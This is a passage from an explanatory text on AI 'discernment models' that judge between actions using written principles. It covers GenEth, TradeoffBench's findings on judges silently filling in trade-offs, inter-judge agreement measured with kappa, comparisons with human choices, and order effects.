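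The worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Leaving the driver alone scores +1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, −1 for keeping to the speed limit and +1 for preventing harm to people. Taking control scores the opposite. The agreed answer is to leave the driver alone, and its scores minus those for taking control are +2, −2 and +2. In another case, the driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason. The agreed answer is to take control, and its scores minus those for leaving the driver alone are −2 for autonomy, +4 for the speed limit and 0 for harm.

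From six such cases, GenEth learned that an action is preferable if it meets any of these clauses, where Δ is the difference in its favour:

1. Δ staying in lane ≥ 1
2. Δ preventing collision ≥ 1
3. Δ preventing harm ≥ 1
4. Δ speed limit ≥ 1 and Δ preventing harm ≥ −1
5. Δ staying in lane, Δ autonomy, Δ speed limit and Δ preventing harm all ≥ −1

Leaving the hospital driver alone meets clause 3. Taking control of the reckless driver's car meets clause 4. Taking control from the hospital driver would fail clause 4 because it scores 2 lower on preventing harm. Clause 4 means the car can stop a driver from speeding unless that would put someone in much more danger. The clause that an action meets is also the explanation for the choice, and GenEth can trace that clause back to the cases that produced it.

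GenEth starts with every minimum at its lowest value, so that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimums until the rule no longer allows any verdict the ethicists rejected. If this also excludes a verdict they accepted, GenEth adds a clause to include it again. After the first driving case, in which a driver steers around an object into a clear lane, the rule was just Δ autonomy ≥ −1. In the second case, a driver was weaving between lanes and taking control was preferable despite the loss of autonomy, so GenEth added a clause for staying in lane.

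Clauses can express policies that weights can't. Anderson and Anderson report an earlier formal proof that linear weights are insufficient. For example, suppose a care agency will accept one point of harm to health to gain one point of confidentiality, but will never accept two points of harm, even to gain four points of confidentiality. The first judgement requires confidentiality to have the larger weight, while the second requires health to have at least twice the weight of confidentiality. No weights satisfy both, but the single clause "Δ confidentiality ≥ 1 and Δ health ≥ −1" does. The six driving cases don't need clauses, because weights of 2 for staying in lane, 2 for preventing harm and 1 for each of the other duties give the agreed answer in all of them.

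The learned rule can also go wrong outside its training cases. If one action keeps the car in its lane and the other avoids a collision, the first is preferable under clause 1 and the second under clause 2. When each action is preferable to the other, GenEth treats them as equally good, which few drivers would accept here. Anderson and Anderson expected more cases to refine the rule.

Five ethicists answered 28 questions to test GenEth, covering medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They gave the same answer as GenEth 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 60% of the questions were training cases and one ethicist worked on the project. Without that ethicist, who agreed every time, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. The most disputed area was whether a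 health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, which is the closest of the four to the home-care case.

GenEth also helps find gaps in a set of principles. If two cases have identical scores but ethicists prefer different actions, the system flags a contradiction, and they have to add a duty or use a wider range of numbers. For example, a home-care agency might want to tell the family in one case but not in another with the same scores. The missing feature could be whether stopping the drug is dangerous.

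*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot for elderly people that uses a rule of this kind to choose its next action. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes/no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree uses those facts to score each of six actions on seven duties, and the learned rule then sorts the actions. If a patient refuses medication, the robot can warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, and then do so if the patient doesn't respond positively.

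That version of the robot could not explain its choices, even with explicit clauses, because much of what it relied on was implicit in the decision tree and the training cases. Liao and colleagues proposed writing out the facts, scores and clauses as formal arguments that a person could follow. A discernment model also produces scores and then applies a rule to them, so a full explanation must give the reasons for the scores as well as the rule.

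### Testing whether the principles settle a pair

People who write a set of principles can seldom give exact weights, but they may be able to give limits, such as that every principle must count for something. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses such limits to test whether the stated principles support a winner. For each principle, the test takes the difference between the two actions, which is positive if A does better and negative if B does, and multiplies it by the principle's weight. It then adds up the results and finds the lowest and highest totals the permitted weights can produce. If both are above zero, A wins, and if both are below zero, B wins. Otherwise the principles don't support either as the winner.

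For the home-care pair, the differences are +1 for health, −1 for the client's choices and −1 for confidences. The weights add up to 1, so if health has weight *h*, the other two share 1 − *h*, and the total is

*h* − (1 − *h*) = 2*h* − 1

If every weight must be at least 0.2, *h* can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, and the total runs from −0.6 to +0.2. Some permitted weightings favour A and others favour B, so the pair is *underdetermined*. An extra statement about the weights can settle it:

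| Limits on the weights | Range of the total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight at least 0.2 | −0.6 to +0.2 | Underdetermined |
| The same, and health at least 0.55 | +0.1 to +0.2 | A |
| The same, and health at most 0.45 | −0.6 to −0.1 | B |
| Every weight at least 0.26 | −0.48 to −0.04 | B |

In the last row, raising the minimum weight from 0.2 to 0.26 caps the weight of health at 0.48 and so decides the case for B, even though the change sounds like a neutral technical adjustment.

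Pan and colleagues call an added statement of this kind an explicit completion if the judge declares it. Naming a winner without declaring the statement is *silent value completion*. The term describes the output, not what went on inside the model. Tightening the limits can settle more pairs but never reverses a verdict reached under looser limits, so a developer can add statements one at a time without changing earlier verdicts. A pair with no differences has a total of zero under every weighting, so the verdict should be "equal".

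Sometimes the judge needs better facts rather than another value statement. Hughes and Nguyen suggest asking whether better measurement would remove the conflict. If it would, the developer should fix the measurement. If not, somebody has to make a policy choice. In the home-care case, the medication record might show that the client can safely miss the drug for several days. The difference for health would be 0, and B would win by strict dominance, without weights. If the record showed that stopping was very dangerous, the difference might be +5. The total would run from +0.2 to +2.6, and A would win under every permitted weighting. A judge that guesses at the medical facts may therefore present a gap in its information as a moral dilemma, or the reverse.

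### What language models do with underdetermined pairs

Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench to measure how often judges fill in missing priorities without saying so. The test uses pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. A program can check each answer for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but one includes all the required working and is too long, while the other is short enough but leaves out a required fact. Neither answer should win, because the criteria have no stated order of importance.

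In the main experiment, the judges received a list showing which answer was better on each criterion and a rule for turning that list into a verdict, so they didn't have to read the answers. An answer won if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Two answers were equal if they tied on every criterion, and the verdict was "underdetermined" if each was better on at least one. The instructions ruled out weights, priorities and majority voting. Of the 4,200 pairs, 2,566 had a clear winner, 289 were equal and 1,345 were underdetermined.

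With reasoning turned off, six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) got every clear pair and every equal pair right. On the conflicting pairs, they named an unsupported winner in anywhere from 9% of cases (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B). The perfect scores on the other pairs suggest that the models could read the lists and apply the easy parts of the rule, but had trouble withholding a verdict when the criteria conflicted.

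Pan and colleagues then repeated the run with the two answers swapped. In 577 of the 2,233 cases with unsupported verdicts, the model picked the same answer again. Each time, it was the answer that was better on more criteria, even though the instructions had forbidden deciding by majority. When the criteria were evenly split, no model picked the same answer both times. The other three quarters of the unsupported verdicts depended at least partly on the order of the answers, so they don't reflect any stable trade-off.

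Reasoning almost eliminated the problem in this setting. Pan and colleagues ran three models on every possible combination of the five criteria, in several formats. With reasoning off, the models named an unsupported winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts. With it on, they did so in 2. In one of those two, the model acknowledged a conflict of four criteria against one but chose the majority side. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 79% of conflicts when given a bare list of labels, but in only 8% when given a table with one row per criterion. A developer who must use a fast judge without reasoning could probably gain a lot from a clearer layout.

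These judges had a rule that told them to withhold a verdict, but most principle sets don't include one. Pan and colleagues therefore gave GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model with reasoning on, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders, for 400 cases. With the explicit rule, it named no winners. When the instructions left the trade-offs open and allowed it to answer "underdetermined", it still named a winner in 176 cases. In 119 of those 176, or 29.8% of all 400 cases, it did not state the trade-off it had used.

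How often it named a winner depended on how lopsided the conflict was:

| Criteria on each side | Share of cases with a winner |
|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 5.4% |
| 2 against 1 | 66.0% |
| 3 against 1 | 83.3% |
| 4 against 1 | 95.8% |

When more criteria favored one side, GPT-6.1-sol either chose that side or named no winner. In the home-care pair, two principles favor booking the nurse and one opposes it, so a judge that works this way would most likely book the nurse. That may well be the right choice, but the number of principles on each side is a poor reason for it, because an author can easily merge or split them.

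Some of the missing trade-offs would be easy to recover, because GPT-6.1-sol didn't have to explain its verdicts, and 52 of the 119 undeclared cases contained no explanation at all. It also did better when judging pairs of chat responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, a task closer to moral judgement. There it named a winner in 36 of the conflicts it reported, and stated the trade-off in 29 of those. A discernment model that has to give reasons might therefore declare its trade-offs more often than TradeoffBench suggests, although neither test involved choosing between actions.

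Values can also enter unnoticed when a judge follows its rule perfectly. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chat responses on which four human raters all saw the same conflict, and told four reasoning models to withhold a verdict on any conflict. The models still named winners in 36% to 86% of their valid answers. This followed the rule, because their own scores showed no conflict in those cases. A judge of the home-care pair could do the same by scoring the two actions as equal on health. B would then win by strict dominance, and the verdict would seem to need no trade-off.

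A verdict can follow correctly from a composition rule and still be wrong for the person it is meant to serve when the scores come from other people. In a separate analysis without an AI judge, Pan and colleagues applied strict dominance to people's own scores for pairs of responses. The result contradicted the person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When they replaced each person's scores with the average of three other raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%.

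### Forced verdicts and declared trade-offs

Principles can leave a case open even when they don't conflict. "Protect health" could refer to the client's health tonight or over the next year, and neither reading specifies how much risk is too much. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model picks one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion people would normally use to settle the meaning. They object most strongly when the model also presents its choice as the neutral or inevitable reading, which they call "normative smuggling". The person relying on the verdict then doesn't know there was a choice to question.

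People and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models differently. First, a model is cheap to run and always available, so its interpretations affect a huge number of cases. Second, people tend to treat its polished answers as final, whereas they might treat a colleague's answer as something to think about. Third, a model's verdict usually lacks the named decision-makers, recorded reasons and appeal process that a court or medical body has. The third reason seems the strongest for a discernment model that labels training data, because nobody affected by the model trained on those labels will see the individual verdicts.

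Constitutional AI is one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main examples. Its principles have to be broad to cover many situations, so the judge has to decide what words like "harmful" mean in each one. Different models can read the same principle differently, but the researchers would still worry if every model agreed, because agreement would make one defensible reading look like the only one. They also doubt that more detailed definitions would fully solve the problem. A definition can specify which kind of harm counts and still leave borderline cases, and a judge that has to choose a label will make the value judgements in those cases itself.

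One objection is that applications need decisions. The client is off her medicine tonight, and an assistant that answers "undecided" and does nothing has in effect chosen to keep her secret, without even arranging the nurse's call. Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly agree. They say that models often have to select one reading to be useful, and that this is a problem only when it causes one of the harms they describe.

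The reply justifies making a choice but not hiding it. A judge could choose B and add that it gave health less than half of the total weight, which the principles neither require nor forbid. That one sentence would give the care agency something specific to correct. Some uses also don't require a decision. An agent has to act, but a developer labelling training data can leave out an underdetermined pair or label it 50/50.

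Stating a trade-off lets people see it, but the trade-off can still be wrong. Pan and colleagues measured this on 30,425 comparisons in which people had scored chat responses on four criteria and also picked an overall winner. Strict dominance settled 78.0% of them. Requiring each criterion to have a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 also settled conflicts of three criteria against one, which raised the figure to 80.5%. Among comparisons with a human winner, the newly settled ones contradicted the person's choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for those settled by dominance. Learning each person's weights from up to four of their earlier choices worked worse. On a different dataset, it settled another 2.3% of comparisons, but 15.1% of the new verdicts were wrong. A care agency probably couldn't set its weights reliably from a few example verdicts.

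The limits on the weights can also protect a particular value. Pan and colleagues tried a version that capped the weight of the safety criterion at 0.55 and the weights of the other three at 0.4. Three criteria could then outvote any single one except safety, and if safety alone favored the other action, the test gave no verdict. A home-care agency could protect health in the same way. This protection is weaker than a veto. A rule such as "never reveal medical information without consent" cannot be traded off against other principles, and Pan and colleagues note that vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules.

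Hughes and Nguyen propose a more elaborate procedure. The system first removes any action that breaks a hard constraint. If a value conflict remains, it weighs moral theories instead of principles. For each action, it multiplies each theory's score by that theory's credence, the confidence level the constitution specifies for it, and adds the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. To make the theories comparable, they suggest rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the available actions.

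That rescaling works badly for a judge choosing between only two actions, because every theory that ranks one above the other gives it 1 and the other 0. Suppose telling the daughter is slightly better under a welfare-focused theory, while breaking the confidence is a grave wrong under a duty-focused one. After rescaling, the two differences are the same size, so the theory with more credence determines the verdict. Hughes and Nguyen say that moving the credences from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 can reverse a choice between two responses, but with this rescaling it couldn't. A discernment model would need a scale fixed in advance across many cases, so that a theory's scores could show when little was at stake.

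Their safeguards are easier to adopt. The system should choose the rule and the action before it writes the explanation, and it should record which value it sacrificed. If small changes to the weights reverse the result, it should stop looking for a single best answer, make sure each value reaches an acceptable minimum, and either offer a short list of options or pass the case to a person. The home-care pair would be such a case if the agency's best guess for the weight of health was close to 0.5, since moving that weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the verdict from the nurse to the daughter.

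## Agreement between judges and with people

Two judges can read the same three home-care principles and choose different actions. They can also agree on one action when most people who read the principles would choose the other. A developer therefore has to check separately whether judges agree with each other and whether they agree with people.

### Judges given the same principles

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, the source of the two prompts tried on the home-care pair, measured how much a verdict depends on the judge when the principles stay fixed. Clifford, Amir and colleagues used three datasets in which people had picked the better of two chat responses. A language model looked at some of these choices and proposed principles that might explain them, such as preferring the response with bullet points. The researchers selected 30 principles and tried to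 predict people's choices on new pairs using only those. They repeated this with six models on each dataset.

For each list of principles, one method had an AI judge read the whole list and choose a response. The others had the model label which response each principle favoured, then used a fixed rule, either a majority vote or a priority order, to turn the labels into a verdict. The AI judge agreed with the majority vote on 73.4% of pairs and with the priority order on 71.0%, while the two fixed rules agreed with each other on 83.4%. A coin flip would agree with any of these methods half the time.

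The AI judge matched people's choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote. That doesn't mean it applied the principles better. Clifford and colleagues point out that an AI judge can add missing criteria and settle conflicts using its background preferences, so part of its accuracy comes from its own criteria and preferences rather than the listed principles.

Better principles reduced the gap. In a procedure called ICAI+, the researchers discarded principles that rarely applied or often failed, and had a model rewrite the middling ones after seeing cases where they worked and where they failed. One of the resulting principles calls for concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". Agreement between the AI judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, though the margins of error, about 4 points either way, overlap. With the new principles, the majority vote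 matched people's choices 64.6% of the time, and the AI judge did so 65.5% of the time. If the principles are well written, a developer who wants a composition rule that anyone can check may therefore lose little accuracy by using one.

Judges also differ on individual principles, before they combine them. When two models considered the same original principle and the same pair of responses, they agreed on whether the principle applied 82.8% of the time. When both thought it applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. A single model, run repeatedly, agreed with itself 87.0% of the time on whether a principle applied and 80.5% of the time on which response it favoured. Two models therefore disagreed on 27.8% of votes about which response a principle favoured, but one model disagreed with itself on 19.5%. Only the remaining 8 points or so come from different models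 reading a principle differently.

Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1 agreed on 79.9% of votes, almost as often as a model agreed with itself, but GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on only 65% to 67%. Stronger judges would probably agree more. But these models compared chat responses that they could read in full. Deciding whether "protect health" favours telling the daughter or booking the nurse requires a guess about what happens next, and two judges can disagree about that too.

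Good predictions also don't show that a set of principles is the right one. Using one of the datasets, DeepSeek V3.1 produced principles about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini produced principles about practical matters such as cash flow. The two lists predicted people's choices on new pairs about equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%.

### Agreement beyond chance

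A percentage of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges would have agreed by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges see the same 100 pairs and each chooses the first action half the time. By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, of the pairs. If they actually agree on 73 pairs, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

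Now suppose the 100 pairs are all about confidences and each judge favours keeping the confidence 90 times. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they agree on 90 pairs, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. These judges agree on 17 more pairs than the first two, but their kappa is slightly lower, because two judges who each favour keeping the confidence in nearly every pair will mostly agree whatever they base their choices on.

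Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more judges. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used it to measure agreement between three judges applying a real and much longer set of principles, OpenAI's Model Spec. The researchers generated more than 300,000 user requests that each put two values in conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Five OpenAI models answered samples of these requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the entire Model Spec and labelled each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

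Each pair of judges agreed on about 70% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which implies that they would have agreed on about 48% by chance. Agreement was similar for single principles, where 72.2% agreement on a two-way choice gives a kappa of about 0.44 if the votes split evenly. But Zhang and colleagues had judges label one answer at a time instead of choosing between two, and they built the requests to be difficult, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary cases.

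This level of disagreement can change a study's conclusions. The researchers took the requests on which the OpenAI models' answers differed most and counted how often all five answers were non-compliant or ambiguous. The share was 9.7% of these requests by a majority vote of the judges, but 49.4% if an objection from any one judge was enough.

Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the spec's wording. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as a sign that a spec needs clearer definitions or more examples. A care agency could do the same by running several judges on past cases and rewriting the principles they split on. The rewriting may help only a little, though. In the reconstruction study, agreement between models on which response a principle favoured was 73.0% after ICAI+, less than a percentage point higher than before. But ICAI+ was meant to predict people's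 choices, and a rewrite aimed at the judges' disagreements might do better.

### Clear-cut and contested pairs

To find out whether judges agree with people, researchers need pairs of actions that people have judged. Current models perform very differently on pairs with an obvious answer than on pairs that divide people.

Moral Stories, the collection behind the small comparator *Moral_Instruct*, is the clearest example of the easy kind. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) measured how often three models chose the moral action in 400 of these stories. GPT-5 chose it 98.8% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B 74.8% and Qwen2.5-72B 49.9%.

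Qwen scored at chance level, which is odd for a model of that size. The one-billion-parameter model behind *Moral_Instruct* scored 66% on Moral Stories before any moral training, although on only 50 examples. Qwen may have had trouble with the format, which required four reasoning steps laid out as structured data, rather than with the moral judgments. GPT-5's score shows that a strong model can handle pairs in which one action plainly breaks a norm. It is much weaker evidence about the home-care pair, where each action has a principle supporting it.

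*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains pairs of actions on which people disagree more. The researchers took short descriptions of actions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, paired them at random, and asked at least five crowd workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

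People had an F1 score of 0.80 on these pairs, and the best model of the time scored 0.78. Lourie and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable score was 0.85. The limit is below 1 because even someone who knew exactly what share of people would choose each action couldn't predict which people the researchers happened to ask.

The same pairs served as training data for Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built to predict people's moral judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe its comparison mode in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* This mode takes two actions and returns the more acceptable one. It was right on 77.8% of pairs, while GPT-3's best score was 55.0% and always giving the more common answer would have scored 51.8%. The researchers left the comparison mode out of their main results because they did not intend people to use Delphi that way.

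These scores are old, and a current model would probably beat GPT-3's easily. The pairs also differ from those a discernment model faces, because the two actions come from different people's lives, such as hushing a toddler and garnishing some eggs. Comparing them requires a general sense of how bad things are, whereas the home-care judge has to compare two ways of handling one situation.

MoralChoice fits that task better. According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), it has 687 scenarios with a clearly preferred action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. Another 680 are dilemmas in which both actions break some rule of common morality, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. Human annotators marked which of ten rules each action breaks. A developer could use the first group to measure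 accuracy and the second to see which rules a judge puts first, but averaging the two groups into one score would hide both results.

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on both clear-cut and contested cases, though with single actions and stories instead of pairs. The clear-cut cases came from ETHICS, where the model decides whether an action is acceptable. The contested cases were full stories from the *Scruples* forum, where the model decides whether the author, the other person, everybody or nobody was in the wrong, or whether there is not enough information to tell. The table gives each model's accuracy with the best of ten prompts and its calibration error, which is the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right.

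| Model | ETHICS accuracy | Calibration error | *Scruples* accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Some of the drop comes from having five labels to choose from instead of two, and from the longer stories. Lourie and colleagues' baseline figures imply that always blaming the other person would give the right label for about two thirds of the original *Scruples* test stories. Unless Thomas and colleagues' sample had a different mix of labels, none of the four models did better than that.

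The calibration errors matter at least as much for a discernment model. Three of the four models were much worse calibrated on the contested stories, where a developer would most want to know that a call was close. Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error hardly changed, so the problem isn't inevitable.

### How far people's choices follow the principles

The people whose answers make up these datasets were not given a list of principles to apply, so a judge that disagrees with them might just be following its principles. Huang and colleagues found a hint of this when they tested six OpenAI models on 100 scenarios. The models matched the human answers 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and could draw on any moral theory. When they had to use a single theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantian duty, they matched 53.4% of the time on average across five theories.

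Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured the gap between principles and choices directly. They define discretion as the freedom an annotator has in deciding which response is better, and they took the idea from legal debates about judges. They used two datasets of human choices between chat responses, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o compared each pair of responses under 21 principles, one at a time, and could also mark a principle as favouring neither. Each pair then belongs to one of three groups:

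| What the principles favour | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus: at least one favours a response and none favours the other | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict: principles favour different responses | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference: no principle favours either response | 33.0% | 47.4% |

Consensus here means strict dominance. When principles conflict, a judge needs a further composition rule. Conflicts were fairly rare, even with 21 principles. Indifference was about twice as common as conflict in HH-RLHF and three and a half times as common in PKU-SafeRLHF, so a judge forced to choose would often have had no basis in the principles for its choice. The home-care pair is a conflict, and a dataset of real care decisions might contain many more conflicts, because people tend to ask for advice when their values clash.

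The researchers call it arbitrary when an annotator goes against a consensus among the principles. Annotators did so in 28.9% of consensus pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. "Arbitrary" seems too harsh, because the annotators had never seen the 21 principles and could hardly have followed them. A consensus can also rest on one minor principle when the other 20 favor neither option.

GPT-4o may also have read the principles differently from the annotators. That would fit Pan and colleagues' finding that strict dominance matches a person's choices much better with that person's own scores than with other people's. The datasets differ, but when people seem to override principles, they may often be applying them in their own way.

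Buyl and colleagues counted how often each principle wins against each other principle when the two conflict. They then gave each principle a priority weight, so that the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two weights into the probability that the annotator sides with one principle over the other. If a group of care workers sided with "keep confidences" over "protect health" in 70% of conflicts between the two, the weights would differ by about 0.85. The weights rank the principles, and the distance between two annotators is the share of principle pairs that they rank in opposite orders. Suppose the care workers rank confidences first, health second and the client's choices third, while a judge ranks health first, confidences second and the client's choices third. One of the three pairs is reversed, so the distance is 33%. Two unrelated rankings would be about 50% apart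 on average.

| Annotator | Went against consensus, HH-RLHF | Same, PKU-SafeRLHF | Distance from people, HH-RLHF | Same, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Chat model (Llama-3 8B) | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |

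GPT-4o rarely went against the consensus, but this result is circular because its own readings defined the consensus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 went against the principles less often than people did, but ranked the principles differently. In HH-RLHF, all three models mostly put supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top, while the human choices favoured rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism and sexism.

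The reward model, trained on people's choices in the same datasets, came closest to their ranking and also reproduced much of their disagreement with the principles. These two results seem to go together, so a developer who wants a judge that applies written principles should be wary of training it on choices people made without those principles.

PKU-SafeRLHF helps put these distances in context because people answered three questions about its responses: which was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking behind the overall choices was 25.6% away from the one behind the helpfulness choices and 32.1% away from the one behind the safety choices. On that dataset, then, changing the question shifted people's priorities at least as much as replacing the people with GPT-4o or Claude did. The models in this study are from 2024 or earlier, so the specific rankings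 may no longer hold.

### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

Several AI judges could agree with each other and still apply a standard that people don't share. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, looked for this in freedom of expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 wrote a legal assessment of each case from its facts. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then compared the assessments with the court's own and rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly each one covered each step of the legal test and how concise it was overall.

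Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but treats ratings of 4 and 5 as closer than ratings of 1 and 5. On thoroughness, alpha was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students. The judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average rating: 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The judges' consistency also depended on the criterion, with an alpha of only 0.08 on conciseness.

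The correlations are weak partly because the students agreed so little with each other, which makes their average a noisy target. By a standard formula, the reliability of three averaged raters is 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. A judge that captured everything the students had in common would then correlate with their average at only about 0.48, the square root of that figure. By this rough calculation, GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks respectable, but Claude's 0.16 still looks low.

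The students' alpha should be interpreted with the same care. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all the ratings were 4s and 5s, so they would often agree by chance. On the simpler question of whether a step of the legal test was present, they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14 because the steps were almost always present and chance agreement was about 96.5%.

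The students and the AI judges did agree on the ranking of the three prompts given to GPT-5.4, with step-by-step instructions from a legal expert coming first. The students found the reasoning weakest in the last step, deciding whether a restriction on speech was necessary in a democratic society, while the AI judges were generally harder on the step before it. A court weighs competing interests in the last step, so it is the part of the task most like what a discernment model does.

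The study covered only 22 cases in one area of law, and the raters graded arguments rather than choosing actions. It still gives a reason not to treat a panel's agreement as proof that its verdict is right. If three judges all choose to book the nurse, they may have applied the principles correctly, or they may share a habit of giving confidences more weight than a care worker would.

### What counts as correct when people disagree

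Suppose ten care workers read the home-care case and the three principles, and six would book the nurse while four would tell the daughter. The usual approach is to treat the majority's choice as the correct answer. A judge that chooses to tell the daughter then gets no marks, even though four of the ten care workers agree with it.

Lourie and colleagues recommend predicting the whole split instead. They score predictions by cross-entropy, which is low when the judge's probabilities match people's choices and high when the judge gives many of those choices a very low probability. If people split 6–4 in favor of the nurse, a judge that gives the nurse 60% scores 0.67, the best possible. One that gives both actions 50% scores 0.69. One that gives the nurse 95% scores 1.23, much worse than the 50% judge, even though it picks the majority's action.

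A judge that gives the nurse 50% might be predicting that people are evenly divided, or it might be unable to predict their answer even though they all agree. Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of their model so that it predicts a range of possible splits instead of one number. A narrow range around 50% means that the case is divisive, while a wide range means that the prediction is uncertain. The change improved the predictions slightly. It would be useful in a discernment model because a divisive case calls for a decision about values, while an uncertain prediction may only require more information, such as the medication record.

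However, a judge that agrees with a crowd is only as reliable as the crowd. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that Delphi's training data mixed moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to it, which is more health advice than a moral judgement. They also doubted that anyone could show that the data fairly sampled the situations that call for moral judgement. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another. For example, a Reddit forum's view of the home-care case would be of little use to an agency that answers to its clients and their families.

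Another option is to use an institution's decisions as the standard. The human rights court gives one official answer per case, but matching it turned out to be a poor test of judgement. The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt. The students' ratings of how thoroughly it reasoned had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether it predicted the court's ruling.

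If the written principles settle which of two actions a discernment model should favour, that verdict is correct even if most people would choose the other action. A program could check the answers in TradeoffBench because its criteria were simple facts about the text. But judging whether an action protects health requires understanding the situation, so people still need to check how the judge interprets each principle.

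If the principles don't settle which of two actions to choose, they alone can't make either verdict correct. People's choices can then help the agency decide which trade-off to write into the rules. Until the agency does, marking a judge wrong for siding with the four care workers means holding it to a rule it wasn't given.

A fairer test would give people and the judge the same principles and the same pairs, and use the people's agreement with each other as the benchmark. If two care workers agree on 75% of pairs and the judge agrees with each of them on 74%, it is about as close to them as they are to each other. If it agrees with them on only 60%, it is applying a different standard, and the pairs on which the care workers agreed are the best place to look for what that standard is.

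## How order, wording and repetition change the verdict

A judge reads the home-care case with "tell the daughter" listed first and chooses that action. The developer swaps the two actions, changes nothing else, and the judge now chooses "book the nurse". The judge may give sensible reasons both times, but each time it chose whichever action came first, so neither verdict is good evidence of which action better fits the principles.

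### The swap test

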